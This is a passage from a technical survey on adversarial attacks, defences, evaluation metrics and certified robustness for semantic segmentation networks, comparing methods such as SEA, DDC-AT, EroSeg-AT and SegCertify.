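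The backbone also matters. A PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 backbone, trained with five steps for 50 epochs, kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU on Pascal VOC at 8/255, far below the UPerNet's 71.7% and 34.6%. The ResNet-50 classifier was already less robust, with 35.0% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images at 4/255 compared with 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T. The decoders differ too, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap. Using the larger ConvNeXt-S backbone helped less, raising mIoU at 8/255 from 34.6% to 36.4% while accuracy fell slightly.

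### EroSeg-AT

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, revisit which pixels to attack. In their preliminary tests, attacking only pixels that the network labelled with a confidence of 1 had little effect. They argue that the network uses context to correct such pixels, so an attack should begin with uncertain pixels and spread from there.

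Their attack, EroSeg, includes a pixel in its loss if the network labels it correctly and with a confidence below a threshold τ. The threshold rises at each step t:

τₜ = 1 − (1 − 0.8) · exp(−0.8t)

This gives 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 for the successive steps of a three-step attack, so even the last step leaves out pixels with a confidence above 0.98. The loss also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. TsallisPGD works in the opposite order, from confident pixels to uncertain ones. Neither paper tests the other's attack, so it remains unclear which order is better.

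EroSeg-AT trains on the clean loss plus a weighted adversarial loss. The table compares it with four other training attacks, including RP-PGD, a 2025 method that concentrates on object regions and boundaries. Each figure averages the paper's results for PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. The attacked columns also average over three test attacks.

| Training attack | mIoU attacked, three training steps | mIoU attacked, seven training steps | Clean mIoU, seven training steps |
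|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.5% | 31.5% | 54.6% |
| SegPGD | 27.8% | 30.1% | 53.7% |
| CosPGD | 28.6% | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| RP-PGD | 29.8% | 32.7% | 58.0% |
| EroSeg | 30.9% | 34.0% | 59.3% |

Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beats the average of the other four methods by more than 2 points, but its lead over RP-PGD, the strongest of the four, is only about 1 point. EroSeg's clean mIoU is almost 5 points higher than with PGD training, although still 8 points below the 67.1% of undefended networks. SegPGD did worse than plain PGD here, contrary to what Gu and colleagues found. This result and the failed attempts by Croce and colleagues to train with their attack losses make it doubtful that a better attack loss reliably produces a more robust network.

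Song and colleagues tested the trained models with PGD at 10 and 20 steps and with CW, an attack originally designed for classifiers, but not with an attack ensemble. PGD was still getting stronger as steps were added. On Pascal VOC, the mIoU of DeepLabV3 after seven-step EroSeg-AT fell from 39.9% at 10 steps to 26.6% at 20. A small step size may be one reason. The paper sets a parameter α to 0.001 without defining it. If this is the step size on a scale of 0 to 1 and the test attacks used it too, 20 steps could move a pixel value by only 5.1/255 from its starting point, although the budget was 8/255. EroSeg-AT needs a test with an ensemble and hundreds of steps before anyone can compare it with PIR-AT.

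### Detecting attacks by comparing crops

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, found that a perturbation computed for a whole image often loses its effect when the network sees only a crop. On a clean image, the labels stay largely the same. Their detector uses this difference:

1. Cut two random crops of 512 by 512 pixels from the image, one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction relative to the other.
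2. Segment each crop separately.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two label maps in the area where the crops overlap.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of crops and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found on a set of clean images.

The crops share 77% to 88% of their area, so a small change of context is enough to reveal the attack. Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on street scenes with two networks, using Dense Adversary Generation and Houdini attacks that aimed for outputs such as a Hello Kitty figure or a single colour. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, or 50% for guessing. The AUC against Houdini on Cityscapes was between 92% and 97% with one pair of crops and 100% with five or more.

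They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Their baseline detector blurs the image and checks whether the labels change. It worked almost as well at first, but its AUC fell to 0% in several tests once the attacker included the blur in the gradient computation. An AUC of 0% means that the detector rated every attacked image as more normal than every clean one.

The informed attacker tried to evade the crop detector by optimising the perturbation for the whole image and K random crops at once, but the detector's AUC stayed near 100%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of crops, since the attacker cannot prepare for every possible pair.

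This is better evidence than most detectors have, but it comes from one kind of adaptive attack, designed by the people who built the detector. A stronger attacker would draw new crops at every step, as expectation over transformation does for random blur or compression, and run for more than the 200 iterations shown in the paper. The unusual targets may also have made detection easier. An attack that removes one pedestrian changes far fewer labels than one that draws a cartoon cat across a street. The detector's mIoU, as the paper defines it, averages only over classes that appear in both label maps. If the pedestrian disappears from one crop and remains in the other, the pedestrian class drops out of the average instead of lowering it.

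### Comparing tasks and measuring uncertainty

Some driving systems estimate depth and segment the scene with the same network. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) uses this to build a detector that compares edges in the camera image, the segmentation map and the depth map. At the outline of a car, all three usually have an edge. If an attack relabels the car as road but leaves the depth estimate alone, the edge disappears from the segmentation map but remains in the image and the depth map. An additional training loss penalizes disagreement between the edges on ordinary images.

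An attacker who knows about this check can attack both outputs:

maximise L_seg(x + δ) + c · L_depth(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here c balances the two losses. To erase the car without triggering an alarm, the attacker would choose an empty road as the target for both outputs. The image's own edges are harder to remove within a small budget, but many image edges, such as shadows and lane markings, have no counterpart in the depth map anyway. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such detectors are useful but not hard defences, since one input can mislead several tasks or models at once. They note that the detectors' developers acknowledge this.

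Uncertainty detectors look for pixels where the network hesitates. Xiao and colleagues measured this by segmenting K crops that contain the same pixel and computing the entropy of the resulting labels:

H = −Σ vⱼ log vⱼ

where vⱼ is the share of crops in which the pixel received class j. If nine of ten crops give "road" and one gives "pavement", the entropy is 0.33. If they split evenly, it is 0.69. On clean images, high values appeared mainly along the outlines of objects.

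The detectors by Maag and colleagues, described earlier, need less computation because they use the uncertainty of a single prediction. They were weakest against an attack that made the network confidently wrong. An attacker who knows about such a detector can deliberately aim for this by adding an entropy penalty to the loss.

### Choosing a defence for the available compute

If a robust classifier is available for the chosen backbone, the best-supported option is to start from it and train only on attacked images. Training with two attack steps for 50 epochs takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training and was enough for a budget of 4/255 on Pascal VOC. Using five steps doubles that compute but raised accuracy at 8/255 from 50.2% to 71.7%, so it is worthwhile if attackers may exceed the training budget.

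A defender who has no robust classifier to start from should add attack steps before adding epochs. Training with five steps for 50 epochs took a third as much compute as training with two steps for 300 epochs. The two models were equally accurate under perturbations of 4/255, but the five-step model was 21 points better at 8/255 and its clean mIoU was 3 points lower. Without a robust classifier, a defender can expect to match the results of starting from one only by using 36 times the compute of ordinary training.

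A defender who cannot retrain the network can still add the crop detector. Five pairs of crops contain 1.25 times as many pixels as a full-size Cityscapes image, so processing them too slightly more than doubles the work per image. Fifty pairs would multiply the work by 13.5. Xu and colleagues object that a detector alone is not enough, because the network's output is still wrong after the alarm. The system therefore needs a safe response, such as slowing down or handing over to a person, and a low rate of false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a detector that is wrong on one clean frame in a thousand would raise 108 false alarms an hour.

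Filters that remove noise from the image also avoid retraining the model. But Croce and colleagues point out that researchers have tested such filters for segmentation only against limited attacks, and that stronger attacks defeated similar filters for classifiers.

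## Measuring robustness without overstating it

A published robustness figure is usually the score that a model keeps under one particular attack. Its true robustness is the lowest score that any perturbation within the budget could cause, so the published figure can be too high but never too low:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of M(ŷ(x + δ), y) ≤ M(ŷ(x + δ*), y)

Here M is a task metric for which higher is better, and δ* is the perturbation that the attack found. The right-hand side is an upper bound on robustness. A better attack could lower it, and we can't rule out that one exists just by running more attacks.

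### Keeping the worst result for each image

An attack ensemble tightens the bound because different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose one attack leaves 10% accuracy on one image and 70% on another, while a second attack leaves 60% and 20% on the same images. Each attack alone leaves an average accuracy of 40%, but taking the lower accuracy for each image gives an average of 15%.

SEA, the ensemble that Croce and colleagues built for segmentation, runs three attacks that differ only in their loss function. Each runs for 300 iterations with a shrinking perturbation budget. The table shows how well the adversarially trained UPerNet performed on Pascal VOC under each attack.

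| Attack | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | Accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% | 31.5% | 10.3% |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| SEA | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

Part of this gain may come from repetition, because running the same loss three times from different random starts and keeping the worst results would also lower the score somewhat. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, SEA's averages varied by less than half a point, but results on single images could have varied more.

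Matyasko and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined attacks with several fixed values of their parameter q. On the same model at 12/255, the best single value left 31.5% accuracy and the combination left 27.2%, slightly below SEA's 28.1%. But the combination left a higher mIoU than SEA (7.3% against 5.5%), probably because none of its losses gives extra weight to rare classes.

All three attacks in SEA use gradients. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, also includes a black-box attack to catch models whose gradients are useless. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of such models. As a partial check, they attacked their robust ADE20K transformer with perturbations made for a less robust version of it. At 8/255, the transformer's accuracy was 63.1% under these transferred perturbations and 33.3% under SEA. If the transferred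 perturbations had done more damage than the direct attack, as happened with CRF-RNN, the gradients would have been suspect.

### Why the worst mIoU is hard to find

For pixel accuracy, the ensemble can treat each image separately, because the dataset score is the average of the image scores. The usual mIoU pools pixels over all images before dividing, so the most damaging choice for one image depends on the choices for the others.

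Suppose a class covers 100 pixels of one image. In a second image, the model gets 900 pixels of the class right, out of 1,000 that carry the class in the prediction or the truth. The attacker can choose between two attacks on the first image:

| Attack | Correct pixels | Pixels in prediction or truth | IoU, first image | IoU, both images pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 910 / 1,100 = 0.83 |
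| B | 30 | 200 | 0.15 | 930 / 1,200 = 0.78 |

Attack A does more damage on the first image, but attack B lowers the pooled score more because it makes the model wrongly assign the class to 100 pixels.

With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ possible combinations, a number with 692 digits. Croce and colleagues therefore use a greedy search:

1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole set, and use its result for every image.
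2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack's result if this lowers the pooled mIoU.
3. Repeat the second step until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes five to ten rounds and almost no compute, since it needs only the stored pixel counts for each image and attack. It may miss the worst combination, but the score it finds is never higher than the score under the best single attack.

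Choosing the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image does not guarantee the lowest pooled mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues select results this way, and for one of their models on Pascal VOC, the ensemble reduced pooled mIoU to 6.20%, while one of its attacks alone reduced it to 6.15%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that their pooled figures are not quite the lowest their attacks achieved.

### Ten attacks on 22 robust models

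Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks at a budget of 8/255 on 22 models trained to resist attacks. Four came from SEA, apparently an early version, since the published SEA has three losses. Another four were ALMAProx, PDPGD and Dense Adversary Generation run at two step sizes. The last two were new and replace the plain gradient step of PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each input value. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other, PAdam-Cos, lowers the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the correct labels.

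Twelve of the 22 models, including the four released DDC-AT models, were trained on batches that were half clean. Under the ensemble, all 12 fell to about zero on every metric, and the highest remaining score was a pixel accuracy of 0.51%. The table shows the results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes before and after the attack. Class-wise mIoU is the usual pooled score, and image-wise mIoU is the average of the scores for single images.

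| Training | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.1% → 0.00% | 67.0% → 0.00% | 51.2% → 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | 92.8% → 0.04% | 64.0% → 0.04% | 49.6% → 0.02% |
| PGD, half clean | 92.6% → 0.01% | 63.3% → 0.01% | 48.3% → 0.01% |
| SegPGD, half clean | 91.8% → 0.00% | 59.9% → 0.00% | 45.9% → 0.00% |
| PGD, all attacked | 84.7% → 48.4% | 34.8% → 15.7% | 33.4% → 15.9% |
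| SegPGD, all attacked | 84.0% → 68.8% | 33.3% → 20.7% | 32.7% → 21.8% |

A tester who had used only Dense Adversary Generation with the smaller step size would have reached the opposite conclusion about DDC-AT. That attack left an image-wise mIoU of 45.29%, close to the clean score, where the ensemble left 0.02%. (The paper's supplement lists the 45.29% under PDPGD, apparently because its row labels are out of order.)

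This contrast shows the danger of a weak attack more than the value of a large ensemble. Seven of the ten attacks left DDC-AT with less than 3%, so any one of them would have revealed its lack of robustness. Using varied attacks matters more for models with some real robustness. Against the model trained with PGD on attacked images only, the strongest single attack used the Jensen-Shannon loss and left an image-wise mIoU of 17.2%, compared with 15.9% for the ensemble. Against the corresponding SegPGD model, the strongest single attack was the new cross-entropy attack with Adam.

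The evidence is firmer for DDC-AT than for SegPGD training. Halmosi and colleagues tested the original DDC-AT models, but they had to train their own SegPGD models with the published code because Gu and colleagues had not released theirs. On Pascal VOC, the retrained SegPGD PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 51.6%, compared with 67.5% for DDC-AT in the same evaluation. Gu and colleagues had reported nearly equal clean scores for the two methods, so the retrained models may be worse than the original SegPGD models.

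### What robustness costs on clean images

Adversarially trained classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images. On Cityscapes, the segmentation models with nearly normal clean scores had no robustness at 8/255, and those with some robustness had lost about half of their clean mIoU. DDC-AT and SegPGD training were reported to give segmentation models considerable robustness with little loss of clean performance, but these results remove most of the support for that claim.

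The two PIR-AT models from Croce and colleagues, which Halmosi and colleagues call SEA-AT, are harder to fit into this pattern. The next table compares them on Pascal VOC with undefended models of the same design and with a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, no defence | 93.1% → 0.0% | 72.5% → 0.0% | 73.3% → 0.0% |
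| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, SEA-AT | 92.8% → 71.8% | 72.1% → 32.8% | 74.1% → 13.2% |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S, no defence | 93.8% → 0.0% | 75.4% → 0.0% | 77.1% → 0.0% |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S, SEA-AT | 93.1% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 32.7% | 75.1% → 12.9% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1% → 46.2% | 23.3% → 5.9% | 36.1% → 13.3% |

SEA-AT lowers performance on clean images by at most two points on any of the three metrics. Its models are also robust by the usual measures. The smaller model kept 71.8% accuracy under the ten attacks, almost the same as the 71.7% that Croce and colleagues reported under SEA, although the two teams prepared the images differently. Halmosi and colleagues still conclude that the models are not very robust, because image-wise mIoU falls to about 13%. Whether these models escape the trade-off therefore depends on the metric.

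The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how the models were trained. The PSPNet in the last row started from an ordinary classifier and trained against attacks of about 8/255, and its clean mIoU dropped to 23.3%. Croce and colleagues trained a PSPNet with the same type of backbone from a robust classifier, against attacks of 4/255, and its clean mIoU was 68.9%. So training on attacked images does not always cause such a large drop. But under attacks of 8/255, the PSPNet from Croce and colleagues kept only 11.2% mIoU. The evidence supports a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that good initial weights can reduce.

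### DDC-AT at smaller budgets

A model that fails completely at 8/255 may still resist smaller perturbations. Matyasko and colleagues tested DDC-AT at budgets of 1/255 and below. The table shows pixel accuracy for PSPNet on Cityscapes. The last column combines attacks with several fixed values of q.

| Budget | No defence, TsallisPGD | DDC-AT, TsallisPGD | DDC-AT, combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
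| 0.25/255 | 7.2% | 62.9% | 61.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.2% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| 1/255 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

DDC-AT clearly changed the network, which kept almost nine times as much accuracy as the undefended one under the same attack at 0.25/255. But the gain has little practical value, because 8-bit images cannot hold changes below 1/255, and at 1/255 the accuracy is nearly gone. Halmosi and colleagues reached the same view after searching for the smallest perturbations that succeed. They found that DDC-AT models resisted only perturbations below about 0.5/255, and undefended models only those below about 0.25/255.

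These results are consistent with the near-zero scores at 8/255, because robustness depends on the attack budget. A claim that a model is or is not robust therefore needs to specify that budget. A test at 8/255 alone would have made DDC-AT look no better than an undefended network.

### Two ways to average IoU

The two forms of mIoU differ in when they divide. With TP, FP and FN counted for class c in image n, and with C classes and N images, they are:

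class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ over c of [ Σ over n of TP / Σ over n of (TP + FP + FN) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/NC) Σ over n and c of [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) ]

Suppose one photograph shows a bird that covers 10,000 pixels and another shows a bird that covers 100. An attack erases the small bird from the model's prediction and leaves the large one intact. The usual metric, IoU pooled over both images, drops by only one percentage point, to 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.99, although half of the birds are gone. The average of the two per-image IoUs drops to (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

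Halmosi and colleagues see this size bias in the SEA-AT models, whose class-wise mIoU under attack is about 2.5 times their image-wise mIoU. The PSPNet trained on SegPGD images shows the opposite pattern. Yet the two kinds of model have similar distributions of single-image scores and almost equal image-wise averages. Halmosi and colleagues think the likely explanation is that SEA-AT protects large objects but not small ones. In their example pictures, attacks erased small birds completely, while much of a large bird survived.

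Erased objects cannot explain the whole drop, though. If the model labels an image's only object as background and gets the rest right, the image still scores almost 50%, far more than the average of 13%. Stray labels are probably another cause. A class that appears only in the prediction has no true positives, so it adds a zero to the image's average. If an image has two classes that each score 90%, and the model labels a single pixel as a third class, such as boat, the image's score drops from 90% to 60%. Testers can separate the two effects by also computing the average over only the classes present in the ground truth.

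The image-wise formula also needs a rule for classes that are absent from both the prediction and the ground truth, because it divides zero by zero for them. The sensible rule is to leave them out and average over the rest. Counting them as zero would make high scores impossible on Pascal VOC, where most images contain only a few of the 21 classes.

Researchers raised the problem of object size before anyone applied it to attacks. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) simulated predictions that gradually grew to fill objects of different sizes. The mIoU rose as the large object filled up but barely changed as the small ones did. The paper proposes a metric that scores objects separately and can report a score for each size group. This metric also covers a case that image-wise mIoU misses, since both forms of mIoU give 0.99 when the large and the small bird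 are in the same photograph.

*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends reporting per-image and per-object scores alongside the pooled score. With one score per image, a tester can plot a histogram, find the worst images and test whether a difference between two models is statistically significant. The histogram is especially useful for attacks because an average score of 40% could mean that the attack partly damaged the segmentation of every image, or that it ruined 60% of them and left the rest intact.

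### The effect of the background

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set. A program that labels every pixel as background therefore has a pixel accuracy of about 74%, and no attack can lower it because the program ignores the image. Both SEA-AT models have lower pixel accuracy than this under attack, but their class-wise mIoU of about 33% shows that they are still far more useful than the program, whose mIoU would be only 3.5% (0.74 divided by 21 classes).

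Halmosi and colleagues recomputed their scores on object pixels alone. Without an attack, the PSPNet trained on SegPGD images had an accuracy of 79.1% on all pixels and 38.5% on object pixels. Under attack, its accuracy on object pixels fell to 9.1%.

The smaller SEA-AT model did much better, with 86.4% on clean object pixels and 53.0% under attack. Leaving out the background lowered its image-wise mIoU under attack from 13.2% to 7.3% but raised its class-wise mIoU from 32.8% to 43.1%. The class-wise score probably rose because background pixels that the model mistook for objects no longer count as false positives. Since removing the background can make a model look better or worse, a study should report results with and without it.

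### How recent studies measure robustness

Studies from 2025 and 2026 follow this protocol only in part. The table compares their main tests with the two ensembles.

| Study | Attacks | Iterations per attack | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 3 | 300 | Worst combination over images |
| Halmosi and colleagues | 10 | 200 or more for most | Worst result for each image |
| *SemSegBench & DetecBench* | 3 | 20 | Worst score over the attacks |
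| Song and colleagues, EroSeg-AT | 3 | Up to 20 for PGD | Each attack separately |
| Matyasko and colleagues | 6 | 300 | Each attack separately |

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* argues that 20 attack iterations are enough, particularly for comparing models with one another. The longer attacks that Gu and colleagues ran on PSPNet support this only for ranking models, because the less robust model kept losing mIoU long after the 20th iteration. The benchmark also reports that mIoU, pixel accuracy and average accuracy per class are strongly correlated. This correlation doesn't rule out a size bias, because none of the three metrics is calculated separately for each image.

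*FSPGD* (2025), which proposes an attack that transfers between networks, likewise reports mIoU separately for each attack, including for adversarially trained models. Separate results suit comparisons between attacks, which is the purpose of both this paper and the TsallisPGD study. They are a poor basis for a claim about a defence, because a reader can find the lowest mIoU among the attacks but cannot work out the worst result for each image.

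### Checking a published claim

A reader can use the following checks on a claim that a segmentation model is robust:

1. **Attack strength.** Look for losses designed for segmentation, about 300 iterations, and evidence that more iterations change little.
2. **Combination.** The study should keep the worst result for each image over several different attacks. For class-wise mIoU, it should search for the worst combination and confirm that the result is no higher than under the best single attack.
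3. **Budgets.** There should be results at several budgets, including 1/255 and one large enough to bring the score close to zero. If no budget does so, suspect the attack or the gradients.
4. **Gradients.** If the defence adds anything beyond adversarial training, the study should include transferred or black-box attacks.
5. **Metrics.** Pixel accuracy alone is not enough. The study should name the form of mIoU, give the image-wise score and explain how it treats absent classes.
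6. **Background.** Compare the accuracy under attack with the share of the most common class, and look for separate results on object pixels.
7. **Clean scores.** The undefended model should have the same design and the same image preparation. Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues averaged predictions over overlapping tiles, and on clean images also over a mirrored copy. Partly for this reason, the clean mIoU of the DDC-AT PSPNet on Pascal VOC is 76.0% in the original paper and 67.5% in the test by Halmosi and colleagues.
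8. **Models.** Check whether the study tested the original weights or a retrained copy, and whether the copy matches the original on clean images.
9. **Wording.** "The model keeps at most 33% mIoU at 8/255 under these attacks" is a claim that an attack can support. "The model keeps 33% mIoU at 8/255" is not.

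## Proving that an output cannot change

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robustness, while certificates give a lower one. A certificate is a proof, sometimes holding with a stated probability, that no perturbation within a budget can change an output or part of it. For a metric M where higher is better,

certified M ≤ lowest M that any perturbation can cause ≤ M under the strongest known attack

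Adversarial training alone gives no certificate. Most certificates for structured outputs extend randomised smoothing, a method for classifiers.

### Smoothing a single label

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. An attacker now adds a perturbation whose overall length, called its ℓ2 length, is ε. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, use the following lower bound on the new probability, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

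p_ε = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

The bound describes the worst case, a network whose class boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the perturbation. The plane then lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image, and the perturbation moves all the noisy copies towards it by ε. The class keeps its majority as long as p_ε exceeds ½, which means that Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ is above zero. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

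For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.674 and the radius R is about 0.17. At p = 0.95, the radius grows to 0.41. Raising the noise level σ usually lowers p, so it does not always enlarge the radius. Earlier guarantees were loose, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight one.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. It uses a small batch of noisy copies to guess the most likely output, then a separate, larger batch to calculate a lower confidence limit for p. The number of copies in the second batch limits the radius. Even if all 100 copies in that batch agree, the 99.9% lower limit is 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933, so the radius for σ = 0.25 cannot exceed about 0.375.

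### Why many labels are harder

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) explains why two direct extensions of randomized smoothing to segmentation fail. One treats the entire label map as a single class. If each of 1,000 pixels independently keeps its label in 99.9% of noisy copies, the entire map stays the same in only 37% of copies (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which is too few for a majority.

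The other extension certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius for the map. One unstable pixel, such as one on the border between road and pavement, can then leave the whole map without a certificate. The chance of error also grows with the number of pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, a Cityscapes map of 2,097,152 pixels could contain about 2,100 false certificates.

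### Abstaining on unstable pixels

Fischer, Baader and Vechev's SegCertify fixes a threshold τ in advance. It labels a pixel only if the evidence shows that the winning class has a probability above τ, and otherwise abstains. Every labelled pixel has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), so unstable pixels no longer reduce the radius of the others.

To limit false certificates, SegCertify tests the hypothesis p ≤ τ at every pixel and applies the Holm correction. For an overall error limit α, the correction sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. For example, suppose four pixels have p-values of 0.005, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.5, and α is 0.04. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.01 and certifies one pixel. Holm's limits are 0.01, 0.013, 0.02 and 0.04, so it certifies three.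 With α = 0.001, the probability that all the certificates on an image are correct is at least 99.9%.

The correction is practical because p-values shrink quickly as the number of agreeing copies grows. If all n copies agree on a pixel, its p-value is τⁿ. For a Cityscapes map, the strictest limit is 0.001/2,097,152, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that limit takes 75 copies at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95, which is consistent with the 100 and 500 copies used in the experiments. With 300 copies, the highest workable threshold under this formula is about 0.93, close to the 0.92 above which certified accuracy collapsed.

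The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images. "Scale" is the size at which the network processed each image. Abstentions appear to count as errors.

| Scale | σ | Copies | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary network | – | – | – | 97% | 81% | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
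| ½ | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| ¼ | 0.25 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 42% | 11% | 229 |
| ¼ | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Most of the lost mIoU comes from training on noisy images, not from abstaining. At full scale, the noise-trained network had an mIoU of only 57% before smoothing. Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains why σ = 0.5 ruins the result at full scale but not at half scale. On the more varied Pascal Context images, SegCertify abstained on 22% of pixels, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.17 was 55%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network.

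The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so a system that relies on it has to run all the noisy copies during deployment as well as testing. At full scale this took almost 180 times as long as a single prediction. The method also works on other outputs that give each part a label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev certified the parts of 3D objects, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theorem to explanations of a network's decisions.

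### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

An unstable pixel often switches between related classes. Suppose a pixel is classified as car in 60% of noisy copies, truck in 30% and road in 10%. At τ = 0.75 SegCertify abstains, although the pixel is classified as some kind of vehicle in 90% of the copies. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the coarser label in such cases.

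The method first uses a small batch of copies to measure the gap between the average probabilities of the top two classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it assigns to the pixel. It then uses a fresh batch to test whether that label passes the threshold, because choosing and testing the label on the same copies would invalidate the test.

Certified accuracy would reward a method for calling everything "object", so Anani and colleagues score each correct, certified label by its detail. With K classes in total, a label that covers G of them earns

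1 − log G / log K

On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, an exact label scores 1 and a label covering four classes scores 0.53. The next table shows averages over 100 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, adaptive | Score, SegCertify | Score, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cityscapes, object boundaries | 19.3% | 13.7% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
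| COCO-Stuff, 171 classes | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Abstentions fall by about 30%, but the score barely rises, because coarse labels receive less credit and some are wrong. The gain matters mainly to systems that can act on a coarse label, such as a car that only needs to know whether a surface is drivable.

### One perturbation for all the errors

SegCertify asks at each pixel whether some perturbation could change its label, then counts the pixels that pass. This allows the attacker a different perturbation for every pixel. A real attacker has to choose one perturbation δ for the whole image, so the count can be too low:

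min over δ of #{labels that δ leaves unchanged} ≥ #{labels that no δ can change}

Suppose a model labels two pixels, using a different half of the image for each. To change either label, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.8 in that pixel's half, and the total budget is 1.

| Attack | Length needed | Possible within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Change the left label | 0.8 | Yes |
| Change the right label | 0.8 | Yes |
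| Change both | √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13 | No |

Separate certificates guarantee neither label. A collective certificate guarantees that at least one of the two survives, though not which one.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues developed the idea in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first appeared in 2021) for networks that label the nodes of a graph. In their models, each label depends only on nodes up to two links away. An optimisation program spreads the attacker's budget over the graph to break as many single-node certificates as possible, and the labels that remain are certain to survive. Letting the program break certificates partially saves time and can only make the guarantee more cautious.

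On Citeseer, a citation graph, the average certified number of attribute deletions rose from 7 to 352. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes still certified at that budget, so a small share certified at very large budgets can raise it a lot. A comparison on another citation graph is easier to interpret: separate certificates covered at least half of the nodes for up to 6 deletions, and the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

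This method's gain over separate certificates depends on locality, and there is no gain if every label depends on the whole input. Many segmentation networks use context from the entire image.

### More noise further away

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extend the argument to models that use the whole image but depend mostly on nearby pixels. They divide the image into a grid. To label one cell, they add little noise there and more noise to distant cells. The certificate for label i then weights the perturbation by location:

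Σ over d of (δ_d / s_d)² < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)²

Here s_d is the noise level at input value d. If the noise is the same everywhere, the formula reduces to the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p). With uneven noise, perturbing a cell far from a label counts less against that label's guarantee, so the attacker must use the budget in different places to change different labels.

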